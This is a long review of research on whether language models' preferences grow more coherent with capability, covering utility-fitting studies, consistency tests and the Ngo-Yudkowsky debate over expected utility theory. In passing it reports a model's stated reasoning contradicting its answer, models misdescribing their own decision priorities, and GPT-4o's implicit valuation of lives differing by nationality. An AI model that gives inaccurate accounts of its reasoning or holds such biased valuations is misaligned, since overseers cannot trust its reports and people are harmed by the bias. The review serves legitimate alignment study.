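In these theorems, the outsider chooses the goals, and the result concerns how well the robot achieves them. This doesn't show that the robot maximises expected utility on its own account. Nor does it show which goals the robot would choose if left alone, or whether its preferences between them would be complete or transitive. The robot could predict the door perfectly and still pay to go round the fruit cycle whenever it had no task. In the 2024 result, too, the researchers supply the utility function used to measure performance.

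The theorems support one of the restrictions that Bales said a useful model would need, that a capable system's probabilities roughly follow the evidence. A system that is good at enough different tasks must in effect have fairly accurate expectations about its environment. The theorems don't restrict what the system wants, which Bales also asked for.

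## Whether present AI systems grow more coherent as they grow more capable

Richens and Everitt's theorems leave open whether a capable system's preferences are consistent with one another. Researchers can test this on language models, which will answer thousands of questions about what they would choose. If optimisation pressure removes incoherence, more capable models should break the axioms less often. In most studies so far, models choose more consistently when they write out their reasoning before answering. Results differ on whether larger models are more consistent than smaller ones, partly because researchers measure different things under the name "coherence".

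### Kayaks, asteroids and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report the best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, and they separately tested how the models treat lotteries.

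A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the team gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. To predict a choice between two outcomes, they divide the gap between the average utilities, *m₁* and *m₂*, by the combined spread of the two curves, whose variances are *v₁* and *v₂*:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The chance that the model picks the first outcome is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the kayak has a mean of 2 and a $10 note a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time. The team fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

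Cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed one. A model that chose between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles.

To test the models on lotteries, the team compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. The difference was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same trend appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

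The team also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted utilities leave a good deal of behaviour unexplained. This test is harder than the others because the questions didn't list the options.

Two further results bear on claims that critics distinguish from the as-if claim. A simple linear formula could estimate utilities from a model's internal activations, and in larger models its estimates were nearly as good as the utilities fitted to choices. This gives some support to the computing claim, but it shows only that the activations contain information about utilities, not that the model multiplies utilities by probabilities and picks the highest total. Larger models also had more similar utilities to one another, which Mazeika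 and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. Bales hoped that research on present systems would narrow down the likely goals of future ones, and he would need results of this kind.

Some of the utilities were disturbing. The team used GPT-4o's utilities for different numbers of lives to calculate that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Like Robert's price for a life, this rate is implicit in many choices, and the model's answer to a direct question may contradict it.

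### What "A or B" leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models favoured one option more strongly, and they treat this decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But a model that may only answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. A person with no preference between the egg and the album would also name one of them if an experimenter accepted no other answer.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness more narrowly still. A model is complete with respect to a menu if it gives no probability to answers outside the menu. A model that always picks an option from the menu passes this test even if it has no preference, while a model with a preference fails if it might reply "neither".

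The order of the options can also distort the results. Suppose a model always answers "A" when two outcomes are hard to compare. Because the team pooled the answers from both orders, it would record each outcome as winning half the time and give both the same average utility. The model's habit of answering "A" would then look like indifference between the outcomes.

The team checked whether superficial changes affected the results by putting the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The resulting utilities were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the broad ranking isn't specific to one prompt, but weaker evidence about close comparisons. A model that reliably ranks very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, can produce high correlations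 while reversing many of its preferences between similar ones.

It is also unclear what a model is reporting when it states a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the written reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-8B, choosing between $20 and $30. The model wrote that it cannot receive money, considered what the user might be testing, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30. A test of consistency would count this as a sensible preference for more money, but the reasoning gives little sign of any preference about the money.

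### Seven steps up a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, and that preferences should also extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven. One ladder describes ten minutes of human happiness, from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. People checked the ladders and picked out 35 for revision. The team then used another model, GPT-5.5, to discard any ladders whose steps were not clearly in order. The experiment used the remaining 100.

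The team compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. They asked about each pair 20 times, swapping the options half the time. A model passes the test for a given ladder and alternative if it never becomes less likely to choose the ladder option as that option improves. Each combination of ladder and alternative counts as one test, so each model takes 3,000 tests.

When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared those versions with a fixed alternative, they passed only 59.5% of the tests, averaged over 16 models and settings. In one example from the web summary of *Incoherent Values?*, the alternative was saving an alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose a person's happiness over saving the alligator when that happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from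 equalling the best moment of the person's life to surpassing it.

The table shows the percentage of tests passed by the six models that the team tried both with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
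| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, but larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both settings, and even with reasoning it did no better than Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which scored 60.0. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more consistent.

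The test is severe, as the team acknowledges. A ladder has six steps, and a model fails if it dips at any of them. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going the wrong way, a model would pass about 60% of the time, which is close to the average. A model can also fail without having cyclic preferences. For example, it fails if it chooses one version over the alligator 90% of the time and a better version 80% of the time, even though it prefers both versions to the alligator.

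Another weakness of the scores is that a model can pass by ignoring the ladder. If it always chose the alligator, its rate of choosing happiness would stay at zero and so never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average choice rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top. With reasoning on, it showed a statistically clear upward trend in only 58% of the tests, a smaller share than any other model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter responses. The score needs a correction for flatness before anyone uses it to rank models.

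### Slips, cycles and awkward wording

An agent with consistent preferences can still make inconsistent choices by mistake. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly one time in ten. If an experimenter asks about each pair once, the chance that the agent's choices form a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If she asks about each pair a hundred times and takes the majority choice, the cycle disappears.

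Suppose another agent picks B over A, C over B and A over C, each nine times in ten. Its choices form a cycle 73% of the time if she asks about each pair once, and almost always if she asks many times and counts majorities. Unlike the agent that slips, this one violates transitivity, because its underlying dispositions form a cycle.

Slips still waste resources. The agent that ranks A highest will sometimes pay a penny to swap A for B by mistake, and will usually pay another to swap back. A patient trader could make money from this, though more slowly than from an agent with cyclic preferences. Developers therefore have a reason to correct both problems, but the remedies differ. Having an agent answer several times and follow the majority would prevent most slips, but would make the agent with cyclic preferences go round its cycle more reliably.

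The bell-curve method in *Utility Engineering* treats every inconsistency as random error. A real cycle in preferences can appear only as a poor fit, so if cycles are rare among hundreds of outcomes, the overall fit will still look good.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures on their ladders are more than noise. They had each model always give its most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness, and most choice rates came out near 0 or 1 instead of near a half. However, this setting also hides how close a decision was, because a model that leans 51 to 49 will give the same answer every time. Swapping the options is a partial check, since it would often change the answer when the lean is very slight. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that models failed more often on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, whereas noise should affect all topics equally. But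 only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so a few badly written sentences could account for the difference.

Wording could cause some of the dips, and repeating the same prompts would not reveal this. Each step of a ladder is a new sentence, and a model might respond to a stray phrase in the same way every time. The team could test this by writing each step in several ways and averaging the results. If the dips disappeared, the model would have stable preferences about happiness and alligators but respond unreliably to wording. That would still be a weakness, since a swindler who knew which phrases worked could use them repeatedly.

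The two studies' results on model size conflict less than they seem to. Most random sets of three outcomes from the first list contain large differences in value, so even a model that slips often on close choices will seldom produce a cycle. The ladders were built to contain small differences, where slips and quirks of wording have the most effect. Mazeika and colleagues also compared models of very different ability, while the strongest evidence against an effect of size comes from three versions of GPT-5.4. Consistency could rise steeply among weak models and then level off.

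*The Hot Mess of AI*, the successor to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, uses "incoherence" in yet another sense. It concerns tasks with a right answer *t*. If a model's answer *x* varies from one attempt to the next, its average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-t)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[x]-t\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

A model's average squared error has a systematic part, which is the squared difference between its average answer and the right one, and a random part, which is the variance of its answers. Suppose the right price for a machine part is £100. One model's answer is always £120. Another's is £80 half the time and £120 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 400, all of it systematic for the first model and all of it random for the second. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors measure incoherence as the random share of the error. They found that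 this share grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting, while the effect of model size varied between experiments.

This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes choices more consistent, because the random share of error can grow while total error shrinks. If reasoning cuts systematic error from 90 to 10 and leaves random error at 10, the random share rises from 10% to 50%, but total error falls from 100 to 20. The measure also doesn't test whether a model satisfies the axioms. A model that pursues the wrong goal perfectly consistently has no random error, and neither does one that violates the axioms by going round the same cycle of preferences every time.

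### Frightened and calm gamblers

Tak and colleagues tested language models from several families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models satisfied these axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning. The team concluded that models often fail even basic requirements of rational choice when they don't write out their reasoning, so it makes little sense to estimate their utilities in that case. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from Liu and colleagues (2024). Models chose almost perfectly rationally when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise their choices were noisy and sometimes did not depend on the probabilities at all.

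Tak and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning turned on. It began choosing a gamble over a sure payment almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff became larger than the payment. It also treated probabilities almost as stated, valued each extra dollar about equally, and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

These choices very nearly maximise expected utility, with money as utility. They may also result from a model identifying a textbook problem and doing the arithmetic. Bernoulli's pauper would be foolish to choose this way, and the model had no information about whether it was choosing for a pauper.

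The model's attitude to risk also changed completely with the prompt. When the team asked it to act like a person feeling fear, it refused to gamble at all, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. The frightened character and the calm one may each have fairly consistent preferences, but someone who could switch the model between them might profit by buying a 10% chance of $100 from the frightened one for $5 and selling it back to the calm one for $9. Whether the model is coherent therefore depends on whether the agent is the model or the character it is playing.

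Some oddities remained even with reasoning. People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B asked less to sell something than it would pay to buy it. The human pattern may prevent good trades, but it doesn't create a money pump, because a person who buys a mug at £8 and sells it at £10 doesn't lose money. An agent that sells the mug at £8 and buys it back at £10 loses £2 each time. Tak and colleagues found a pattern similar to Qwen3-4B's in other reasoning models, and suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to offer generous prices.

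Qwen3-4B also required less compensation for long delays than for short ones, though the larger Qwen3-8B did not. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet on an event of unknown probability, much as people do with Ellsberg's urn. This preference doesn't violate independence by itself, since the model may have assigned the event a probability below 50%. It would be a violation only if the model also preferred the known chance to a bet against that event.

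### Diagnosing a patient

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task more like a job than choosing between kayaks and asteroids or considering an imaginary gamble, neither of which has consequences. The models received information about patients in four medical settings: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill.

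From the decisions and the estimates, the team inferred the costs each model seemed to place on a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral, choosing those that best explained its decisions while allowing for random slips. Suppose the costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. If a patient has a 30% chance of being ill, the expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so an expected-utility maximiser defers. At 10% it rules illness out, and at 60% it diagnoses illness. The team then counted how many of each model's decisions matched its inferred costs.

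| Model | Costs the model says it uses | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when the prompt includes its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models were poor at describing their own priorities, so asking a system for its utility function is unlikely to work. Their decisions were more consistent than their descriptions, but high scores in the middle column can be misleading. A model that defers every time scores 100% without weighing anything, because a deferral cost of zero explains all its decisions. Some of the models deferred in nearly every case in some settings, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 is more coherent when it reasons less.

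The last column shows a clearer failure of consistency. The team added only a probability that the same model had already given. An agent that was already using this probability would have decided as before. Instead, the reminder made the models follow a consistent rule more closely, but a different rule from before. They became more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had risen.

Yamin and colleagues build on an earlier test, which used the same patient data to check whether a model's stated probability includes everything its decisions reveal about the patient. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 30% chance of illness, then diagnoses half of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probability left out. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, summarises the results as showing violations,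 though the plain question about probability that Yamin's team uses here performed comparatively well.

Treating a model as a rough maximiser can help to predict the effect of one change but mislead badly about another, which bears on Bales's doubts about whether expected utility theory helps with prediction. The team told the models to adopt particular costs, and used the fitted costs to predict how much the decisions would improve by that standard. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the team instead supplied the true probability of illness, larger predicted gains went with slightly smaller actual ones, a correlation of −0.26. The team had wrongly assumed that new probabilities would leave the model's costs unchanged.

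### Charging models for inconsistency

If incoherence is a defect, developers can train against it directly. Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests doing this with penalties derived from representation theorems. A developer can generate choice problems automatically, without anyone supplying the right answers, then measure how far a model's answers are from satisfying a theorem's conditions and penalise the distance.

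One penalty concerns probabilities. A bettor places stakes *bᵢ* on or against events *Eᵢ*, to which the model has given probabilities *p(Eᵢ)*. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\,\min_{\omega}\,\sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\right), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here *ω* is a possible outcome, and the indicator term equals 1 if *Eᵢ* happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bettor can stake 50p against each. He makes 5p whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent with one another.

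Another penalty measures inconsistency in shopping choices. Suppose a model with £10 to spend buys four apples and two pears when apples cost £2 and pears £1, but two apples and four pears when the prices swap. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for £8, so each basket counts as better than the other. To remove the contradiction, the comparison must leave out baskets that cost 80% of the budget or more, which gives a penalty of 0.2. Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and Andrews reports that it scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect, and did better than people. But the tests had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the opportunities for a contradiction.

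Another penalty applies to probabilities and utilities together. Suppose a model buys securities that pay out if it rains and others that pay out if it doesn't. It buys more of the rain securities when they cost twice as much as the others, and more of the dry-weather securities when those cost twice as much. A buyer who is cautious or neutral about risk would make the first choice only if she thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if she thought dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. Andrews knows of no one who has run this test on a language model.

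He proposes these penalties without reporting a training run, but he cites other work suggesting that training can reduce incoherence. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model's forecasts. Its probabilities became harder to exploit, although the training did not target consistency. This is the best evidence here for the coherence argument's central claim, that pressure to perform well removes inconsistencies as a by-product. However, the result concerns probabilities, and accurate forecasts should be consistent with one another because the world they describe is consistent. That is not a reason to expect a model rewarded for forecasting to acquire consistent preferences.

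Andrews also reports that Chadwick and colleagues demonstrated the danger that motivates such training by using language models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences to construct bets and trades on which the models were certain to lose money.

But a penalty of zero doesn't show what a model's objective is. A medical model that consistently treats a missed cancer as less serious than a false alarm would incur no penalty, and would make the same terrible decisions more reliably than an inconsistent model. Andrews states that both the probabilities and the utilities of a fully consistent model could be awful, so developers need other methods to make the objective a good one. This is Shah's objection as an engineering problem. The penalty also covers only the choices that the developer samples, and a model might become consistent about synthetic fruit without becoming more consistent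 elsewhere.

Developers also have to decide which inconsistencies to penalise. Andrews notes that full expected utility theory rules out an aversion to unknown odds, which some people might want in a cautious system, and suggests using weaker axioms where appropriate. Thornley's group deliberately trained its agents to have preferential gaps. If developers choose how coherent to make their models, a trend towards coherence will reflect those choices as well as the effects of greater capability.

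### Results that could settle more

The models in these studies are well behind the strongest current ones. *Utility Engineering* dates from the period of GPT-4o. The diagnosis study used GPT-5, and the ladders went up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the most detailed results on risk come from a model small enough to run on a laptop. None of these studies includes Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the most capable models, which are the most relevant to a forecast about advanced AI.

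Running the same experiments on newer models would help. If Yudkowsky's guarded claim is right, people will find it harder and harder to devise a test that a highly optimised system fails by a wide margin. Better scores on old tests would be weak support, because developers can train on those tests. The support would be stronger if a team that had never seen a model spent months looking for profitable inconsistencies and found none. A simple trick that kept taking money from each new generation of models would be a serious problem for the claim.

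People who defend preferential gaps need an experiment showing that a model will still choose either the egg or the album when a dollar is added to one of them, and that it will refuse the series of trades that would lose it the dollar. Forced choices between pairs of outcomes can't show this. A similar experiment could test whether a model with unusual attitudes to risk avoids losses by keeping to a plan, by offering it Allais's gambles all at once and then in stages. Reasoning models tend to follow average payoffs, so they are less likely to show the usual human pattern, at least when they know the odds and nobody has told them to be afraid.

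The important measurement for Shah's objection is how well utilities fitted in one setting predict behaviour in another. An experimenter could fit utilities to thousands of a model's forced choices, then give the model a budget, some tools and a week of real work. Its high consistency scores would help her forecast its behaviour only to the extent that the fitted utilities predicted how it spent the money.

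Researchers could test Grace's view that coherence is a force by giving a purchasing model a cycle in its preferences, varying how much money the cycle costs it, and recording how soon training removes the cycle. They could then check whether a similar cycle also disappears in a part of the model's work where inconsistency carries no penalty. If it does, the pressure towards coherence extends further than Bales expects. If only the costly cycle disappears, a system could look entirely coherent in the situations its developers reward but remain incoherent elsewhere.

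## What a general theory can say about systems nobody has observed

However well researchers test today's models, they need some theory to apply the results to systems nobody has built. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued online about whether expected utility theory is good enough for this. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with it in advance. Yudkowsky had few to offer, and thought this mattered much less than Ngo did.

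### From the savanna to the moon

Ngo asked whether the theory's successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped people's ancestors to survive on the savanna, and their descendants went to the moon. He thinks they could do this because the pattern behind human competence is simple. People want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and combine the two when they decide what to do. The brain is large, but a simple pattern in it can still work in situations that only weakly resemble those it evolved in.

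Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions, not evidence that the abstraction is good. Yudkowsky said such predictions are rare because people usually already expect the same things from common sense. For example, the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for a way around it. Yudkowsky compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. That prediction seems obvious only because everyone already knows what people are like. If evolution hadn't shaped their minds, people might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills.

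Ngo's best argument is that, in hindsight, people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thinks the only reliable protection is to make predictions that could turn out false. It would be strange, in his view, if a theory that supports such strong claims about future machines led to no new predictions about anything people can check today. He thinks the shortage of examples makes the lack of predictions more worrying.

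Yudkowsky's best argument is that nobody can avoid relying on some theory. He counts only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings, and everyone has already seen both. People who refuse to reason from them will still base their expectations about AI on theories they haven't spelled out. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should make his best guess at which way is north and start walking, though with less confidence than if he had a map. He also accused Ngo of applying his standard selectively. Ngo was impressed by Paul Christiano's arguments that AI progress will be gradual, and Yudkowsky doubted that Ngo had asked what detailed predictions those theories had made.

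The accusation of selectivity is fair, but it doesn't make Apollo better evidence. The people who built the rockets presumably had the same inconsistent attitudes to risk as everyone else, and committees made many of their decisions. Apollo therefore shows that minds which only roughly resemble expected utility maximisers can achieve extraordinary things. A defender can answer that they succeeded because of that resemblance. Testing this would require comparing minds that resemble maximisers to different degrees, which Apollo alone doesn't allow.

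### Mathematics and the things it describes

After the conversation, Yudkowsky argued that Ngo had confused two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical claim, and astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is mathematics, and nobody has used it to make a comparable discovery. Ngo had suggested counting applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve, as successes for probability theory. Yudkowsky replied that every useful algorithm based on expected utility would then count as a success for expected utility theory, which he thought set too low a standard. A sensible critic of Newton would have asked how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful.

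If you mix a litre of water with a litre of alcohol, you get slightly less than two litres. The liquids' masses add up but their volumes don't, which doesn't make arithmetic false. Similarly, no experiment on an AI system could refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the theorem provides no evidence that any particular system satisfies its axioms, even approximately.

Yudkowsky's distinction therefore answers only part of Ngo's complaint. The theorem can be trusted without a confirmed prediction like that of Neptune's existence, but the claim that advanced AI systems will behave approximately as the mathematics describes is empirical, and it is reasonable to ask for predictions that test it.

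Ngo thought we first need to ask whether the theory is precise enough to apply to real systems at all. In a casino game, someone has specified the outcomes and their probabilities. Outside such artificial settings, he suspected that people were relying on vague intuitions about how to extend the formula. He compared this, with deliberate exaggeration, to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows and markets can be turbulent, though only metaphorically. He gave cultural evolution as a more realistic example. It is real and matters a great deal to human history, but he wouldn't rely on the comparison with biological evolution in a world where AI systems were shaping culture.

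That is why he wanted advance predictions. He compared them to bets, which help distinguish real predictions from explanations made up afterwards. People who share a precise concept should be able to work out its implications before they see the answer, whereas almost anyone can fit a metaphor to past events.

Yudkowsky's use of "coherence" gives this worry some force. In a passage that appears in *Consequentialists*, he hopes that people will learn to see coherence in a cat that walks across a room without tripping over itself. The cat's legs work together well, but we can't infer from this whether its preferences between lotteries satisfy independence.

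### What physicists have that forecasters lack

Yudkowsky himself pointed out that he would talk differently about thermodynamics. If someone proposed a perpetual motion machine, he would say that it can't be built, and the debate would be over. Others took up the comparison. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to how efficiently an engine can turn heat into work, and that it depends only on the temperatures at which the engine takes in heat and gives it off. Later physicists derived the formula around 1850:

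$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

An engine that takes in heat at 500 K and gives it off at 300 K can turn at most 40% of the heat into work. If an inventor demonstrated one that seemed to convert 50%, a physicist would look for a hidden power source before doubting the second law of thermodynamics.

She would be right to, because people have repeatedly tested the link between this formula and real engines. Anyone can measure an engine's temperatures, heat and work without first assuming that it obeys the limit, and no engine has exceeded the limit in two centuries. One participant in the discussion added that conservation of energy follows mathematically from the laws of physics staying the same over time. To doubt it, a critic must find a mistake in the proof or reject well-tested physics. This participant thought that critics of expected utility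 theory should likewise say where the theory fails, and that asking for advance predictions was a shortcut.

Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People can propose deep connections between advanced AI and capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics, and nobody should have to accept such a proposal just because no one has refuted it yet.

Thermodynamics also differs from coherence arguments in a way that favours Ngo. An agent with circular preferences can exist, although it gets poorer, while an engine that beats Carnot's limit cannot. Thermodynamics alone rules out the engine, but to conclude that advanced AI systems won't have circular preferences, we also need to know how developers train them and whether anyone will notice and correct the losses.

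### A test on bacteria

John Wentworth accepted Ngo's challenge and proposed some predictions about the chemistry of bacteria that he hadn't seen anyone check. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids and fats for its membrane, among other things, and it can often convert one substance, A, into another, B, and back. This is useful because its surroundings sometimes provide a lot of A and little B, and sometimes the reverse. But running both conversions at the same time would usually waste energy, so Wentworth predicted that the bacterium would suppress one or the other.

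Wentworth generalises this to the whole network of reactions. At any given moment, he predicts, an observer can assign a value to every substance so that the cell suppresses each reaction that would reduce total value. If a reaction uses up $a_i$ units of substance *i* and produces $b_i$ units, and $v_i$ is the value of one unit, then the cell should run the reaction only if

$$\sum_i b_i v_i \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i v_i$$

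Suppose a cell can make B from A by spending one unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. B can then turn into C, and C back into A, without using or producing any ATP. If all three reactions run at once, the values must satisfy

$$v_B \ge v_A + v_{ATP}, \qquad v_C \ge v_B, \qquad v_A \ge v_C$$

Adding these together gives $0 \ge v_{ATP}$, so one set of values can fit all three reactions only if ATP is worthless. The cycle has the same structure as the fruit example, with ATP lost instead of pennies. In a network of hundreds of reactions, the same set of values has to fit every reaction that is running. Such values exist as long as no combination of those reactions uses up something useful and gives nothing back.

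So far the prediction involves utility but no probabilities. To add probabilities, Wentworth considers resources that an organism stores for later, like fat. The value of a store should be a weighted sum of its values in the different environments the organism may face, such as a lean one or a rich one, with the same weights for every store.

| Store | Value in a lean future | Value in a rich future | Value now |
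|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the cell treats X as worth 2, the lean future must have a weight of 0.25, and if it treats Y as worth 3, the rich future must have a weight of 0.75. Z must then be worth 4. If the cell gave up other resources to store Z as though it were worth 6, no set of weights would fit its behaviour.

Wentworth expects exceptions to his prediction, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a substance at a steady level or to respond quickly to a change, and because the values he uses leave out the benefit of information. If the prediction fails somewhere, he expects biologists to find that the apparent waste does something useful they hadn't understood. A critic objected that no result then seemed able to count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this expectation is also a prediction, and that if biologists investigated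 the waste and found that it did nothing, he would count that as very strong evidence against expected utility theory.

Nobody appears to have run Wentworth's test as he described it, but biologists have measured some of the cycles it concerns. *Escherichia coli metabolism under short-term repetitive substrate dynamics* describes several of these "futile cycles" in a common gut bacterium. The cell tightly controls one of them, between two forms of a sugar, as Wentworth would expect. Another uses more energy the more slowly the bacteria grow, and it reached 8.2% of the ATP they produced when they took almost three days to double in number.

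An 8.2% loss is large enough to need an explanation, and biologists have offered several. According to *Maximizing efficiency of rumen microbial protein production*, it isn't clear why microbes spill energy, but they may do it to starve their competitors or to start growing again quickly when conditions improve. A cycle could also give the cell finer control. If 100 molecules a second go one way and 95 go back, the net flow is 5. Speeding up the forward reaction by 5% doubles the net flow to 10. The wasted energy would then serve to make the net flow more sensitive to small changes. *Controlled burn*, a review of energy spilling in bacteria, reports that biologists increasingly recognise a role for futile cycles in signalling. This is roughly the pattern Wentworth's fallback predicts.

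However, a biologist can think of a use for almost anything, and apparent waste can also be blamed on the bacterium's surroundings. *Constraint-Based Model of Shewanella oneidensis MR-1 Metabolism* suggests that the bacterium may waste energy when oxygen is plentiful because it is adapted to places with little oxygen. That is plausible, and Wentworth's version allows for it by basing the weights on ancestral conditions. But if every failure can be put down to an unknown function or an unfamiliar environment, the test can't refute anything. To avoid this, a researcher could name the supposed function first, then disable the cycle and see whether the altered bacteria perform that function less well. If the altered bacteria did at least as well as unaltered ones in every condition their ancestors commonly faced, the cycle would be waste.

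Biologists already calculate values for the substances in a cell. *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth* uses "shadow prices", which measure how much an objective such as growth would change if the cell had slightly more of a substance. But these calculations assume that the cell maximises the objective, so they can't test whether it does. Wentworth's test would require measuring which reactions are running and then looking for values that fit them all.

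The closest thing to a real test is an experiment on worms. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes how worms chose between two kinds of bacteria when each was diluted to varying degrees, so that they had to swallow more liquid for the same amount of food. Their choices fitted a utility function that economists often use to model human shoppers. With only two foods, the worms had few opportunities to choose inconsistently, and the experiment didn't involve gambles. Still, it shows that an animal with a very small nervous system can act as if it were maximising utility, at least when choosing food.

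It is much harder to work out a whole organism's utilities from its physical make-up. *Embedded Agency* describes a bacterium as an approximate expected utility maximiser, then asks what equations we would have to solve to find its utility function. If nobody can write those equations for a bacterium, Ngo has a point when he says that the theory is well defined only in artificial settings.

Ngo welcomed Wentworth's proposal and thought that collecting more predictions like it was one of the most promising ways to settle the disagreement. But if the prediction held in bacteria, that would mainly show that natural selection removes waste under familiar conditions, and would provide little evidence about goals. Wentworth distinguishes coherence from the pursuit of goals, and thinks each can occur to some extent without the other. A hillside has a consistent height at every point, so nobody can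 walk in a circle and end up higher than they started, but the hillside has no goal. Conversely, an agent with enormous resources can reach its goal while wasting most of them.

### Right about the wrong subject

Yudkowsky has relied on a general argument about AI before, and AI then developed differently. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and its abilities grow very quickly. AI did progress rapidly in the years that followed, but it did so through people training neural networks with far more computing power, and humans still designed the systems.

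Yudkowsky thinks his argument was correct but about the wrong subject. He still expects a sufficiently capable system to improve itself explosively. He says his mistake was to concentrate on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and overlook a more boring way that came first. He compares this to a company that plans, perhaps very well, how its app will handle a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

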